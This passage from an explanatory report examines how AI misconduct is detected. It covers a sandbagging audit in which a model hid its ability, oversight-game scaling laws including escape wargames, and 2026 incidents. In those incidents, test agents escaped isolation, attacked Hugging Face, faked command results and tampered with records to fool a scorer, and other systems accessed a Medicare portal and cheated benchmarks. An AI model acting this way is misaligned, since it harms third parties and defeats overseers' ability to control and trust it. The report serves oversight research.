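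The blue team had three or four members, who spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase and could read transcripts, question the models and use probes. They classified one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also gave false positives, and the team didn't trust them.

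In a second phase, the team had up to 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out Cedar's hidden ability, and the team now identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one honest model but changed their minds about the other sandbagger, which they had caught before, so their correct verdicts rose only to two out of five. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at least two right about 81% of the time. With one team and five models, the experiment can't measure how much training access helps. It does show that the same people could judge Cedar correctly once they had a better way to get evidence from it.

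The sandbagging was harder to detect than to remove. Training on a correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which looked suspicious. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a precaution, even when nobody knows which models need it. They caution that it might not work on models that learned to sandbag in another way.

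### Oversight and the capability gap

None of these audits varied the capabilities of both sides systematically. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so by having many AI models play games against one another. They call the deceiver Houdini and the evaluator the Guard. Each model receives two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role, on the scale that chess players use. The evaluator's chance of winning is

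p = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G) / 400))

where *E*_H is the deceiver's rating in the game and *E*_G is the evaluator's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An evaluator rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at the game, not general capability. To connect the two, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, as a rough measure of general capability, *g*. They propose that a model's rating in a game stays at a constant *E*₁ until *g* reaches a threshold *g*₁, then rises linearly with slope α, and levels off when additional capability no longer helps. In the rising part, the rating is *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁). Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

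In these terms, Claim 2 is that α is close to zero for evaluators. Suppose an evaluator and a deceiver start evenly matched, and the evaluator gains 200 points of general capability. With α = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 76%, but with α = 0.25 it rises only to 57%. The flat human result could mean that people are on a plateau, or that they are on a slope but differ too little in capability for it to be detectable. Weak cues would make the upper plateau start at a lower level of capability, because an evaluator that already uses every available cue can't improve further.

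The researchers then fitted straight lines to the results of four games meant to resemble oversight.

| Game | Evaluator's task | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret killer among them | Helps both sides, evaluators more |
| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and picks the correct answer | Helps the judge, not the debaters |
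| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Helps both sides, deceivers more |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, and a third model decides what happens | Helps the monitor, not the escaping AI |

More capable evaluators did better in all four games, which counts against a general version of Claim 2. Debate comes closest to testing the claim, because the judge receives a finished transcript and can't ask questions. But the judge may already know the answer, and greater capability made little difference on one of the four question sets. In Mafia, a more capable villager can also ask better questions, so some of the benefit may come from getting more information.

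In Backdoor Code, the deceivers' ratings rose steeply with capability, while the evaluators' rose only slightly. The more capable deceivers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those written by more capable models were no harder to spot. Greater intelligence made the deceivers better at programming but not at concealment, at least in short programs whose flaws were often obvious to people.

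Engels and colleagues also examined whether a chain of evaluators could close a large capability gap. A trusted weak model would check a somewhat stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and four steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only about 41% of the time. Using the best number of steps for each game, and a final model 400 points more capable than the first evaluator, they estimated the chance of success at 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

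The exact percentages deserve little confidence because the researchers extended fitted lines to capability levels they had not tested and treated the steps as independent. They also told the models to deceive, and a model pretending to escape may behave differently from one that is trying to. The large differences in slope between games are more useful, because they give overseers a reason to choose forms of checking where added capability helps the evaluator more than the deceiver, and to measure this for the task at hand.

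## Investigations of real AI incidents in 2026

In the audits described so far, researchers had planted the misconduct, and the investigators knew there might be something to find. Nobody has that advantage in a real incident. Two incidents involving OpenAI's systems and one evaluation in which a model cheated give some idea of how people discover misconduct in practice.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

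In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of them exchanged messages through an internal server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

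| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the server |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
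| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that looks for anomalies in security data and uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. But it still did not know which model had carried out the attack.

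OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the credentials his favourite detail of the story.

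Attributing the attack therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in and four days from its disclosure. It also involved some luck, because the alert of 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate, although the server's name in Hugging Face's records could eventually have led someone to OpenAI.

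The decisive clues in this sequence were network activity, an outage, unusual account activity and matching credentials. Nobody seems to have caught an agent by doubting something it said, but the agents were not giving a human overseer an account of their work that could have aroused suspicion. The case shows that records can expose misconduct, not that an evaluator judging the agents' statements would have failed.

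### Warnings without a response

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of these messages even after the outage in July. The people examining the evidence had worked out much of what was happening, but OpenAI let the tests continue. Better records or a cleverer evaluator would not necessarily have prevented this.

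OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false positive rate. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

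### Inferring the agents' motive

After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had looked for these in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes a search for solutions.

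The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, where roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. To study motives, they had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%.

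These percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because the researchers had no time to inspect the classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so learning about the scorer might have helped them when stealing more answers would not. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

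The agents' attempts to fool this imaginary check resemble tactical deception, since they depended on what result the agents expected the scorer to give. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases the researchers saw, the reasoning was always about tricking the automatic scorer, not people. There was much less evidence of deception aimed at humans, though some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face.

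The records were also less trustworthy because about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made serious mistakes in its analysis, at one point missing a large amount of data and at another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the model's account did not make the deception clear. The researchers did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed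 if it had.

The investigators were less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no human could have read everything in six days. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI on the analysis.

More complete records also changed the researchers' understanding. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts chosen for signs of the intrusion, and later 1,196 chosen because the agents had used the message board. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents.

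OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the researchers couldn't question or rerun it, which is one of the main advantages of investigating an AI system. An obvious test of their theory would have been to replay the moments before agents joined the attack, adding the information that the scorer checked only the answer. If the agents had then submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face, the theory would have been much stronger.

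The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say they stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation that included root causes could take weeks or months.

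### The Medicare portal

Discovery took much longer when an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access only in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

These dates don't show how OpenAI found out, so the case is better evidence of delay than of which detection methods work. It also shows that any list of incidents is likely to be incomplete. At the end of July, when the Hugging Face attack was already public, even OpenAI's own list of known incidents would have omitted the Medicare case. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August doesn't mention the case either, though that report was about a different incident.

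### Cheating and ground truth

In METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, knowledge of the task exposed the model's cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol's result depended heavily on how METR scored its cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. To choose between these figures, the evaluator has to know which solutions the task allows, but doesn't have to judge whether the model sounds honest.

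An overseer who knows the right answer can still miss cheating, because a cheating agent may submit that answer. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it exactly, and the automatic scoring rewarded it. A later review of chains of thought exposed this kind of cheating. To catch it at the time, the scorer would have needed information about how the agent obtained its answer.

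ExploitGym may contain further examples. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its 898 tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to complete in the intended way, but OpenAI found only 198 that no model had ever answered correctly. If the estimate is right, models correctly answered about 70 or more impossible tasks, presumably by routes the test did not allow. The estimate may instead be too high. An overseer who knew for certain which tasks were impossible could use them as a check, since any apparent success would indicate cheating or a fault in the test.

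### What discovered cases leave out

None of these cases gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar acts went unnoticed. Known cases also tend to overrepresent the kinds of misconduct that are easier to discover. Suppose AI systems commit 100 break-ins and tell 1,000 serious lies in a year, and people discover 60% of the break-ins but only 2% of the lies. The public would then know of 60 break-ins and 20 lies, even though lies were ten times as common.

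The known incidents, like the survey of lies that students had discovered, leave out lies that left no evidence. Victims of break-ins have their own records and a reason to investigate, while a user who receives a subtly false answer may have neither. The 2026 cases mostly involve unauthorised acts, so they provide little evidence about how well people detect AI systems' lies.

Incident investigations can still show that something is possible. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can cause serious harm while their developer has evidence of their misconduct but fails to act on it. It also provides real examples of deceptive behaviour that researchers could use to test detectors, though only of a kind that investigators managed to recognise.

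### Better records or better evaluators

The Hugging Face case supports Claim 4, that detection improves mainly through better evidence. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers by comparing its records with another company's, much as people usually discover lies later from other evidence. But evidence and scrutiny of behaviour are harder to separate for AI agents, because reading a log of an agent's actions and reasoning involves both. Chains of thought were important for inferring the agents' motive, though they are not always a reliable guide to a model's reasons.

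Evaluators' capability mattered more once there were records to interpret. Nobody could have worked through the transcripts so quickly without AI analysts, and the analysts' mistakes suggest that better ones would have found more in the same material. This counts against extending Claim 2 from short statements to large investigations. However, Hugging Face's first obstacle was safety guardrails rather than capability. It initially tried leading commercial models for its analysis, but their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used an openly available model running on its own computers.

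No investigation compared stronger and weaker evaluators on the same records. OpenAI could make this comparison by giving several models only the evidence available on 27 June and asking whether the test should continue. The models would have to predate the incident, or at least have no knowledge of it. The comparison should also include similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, because otherwise an evaluator that recommended stopping every test would get a perfect score.
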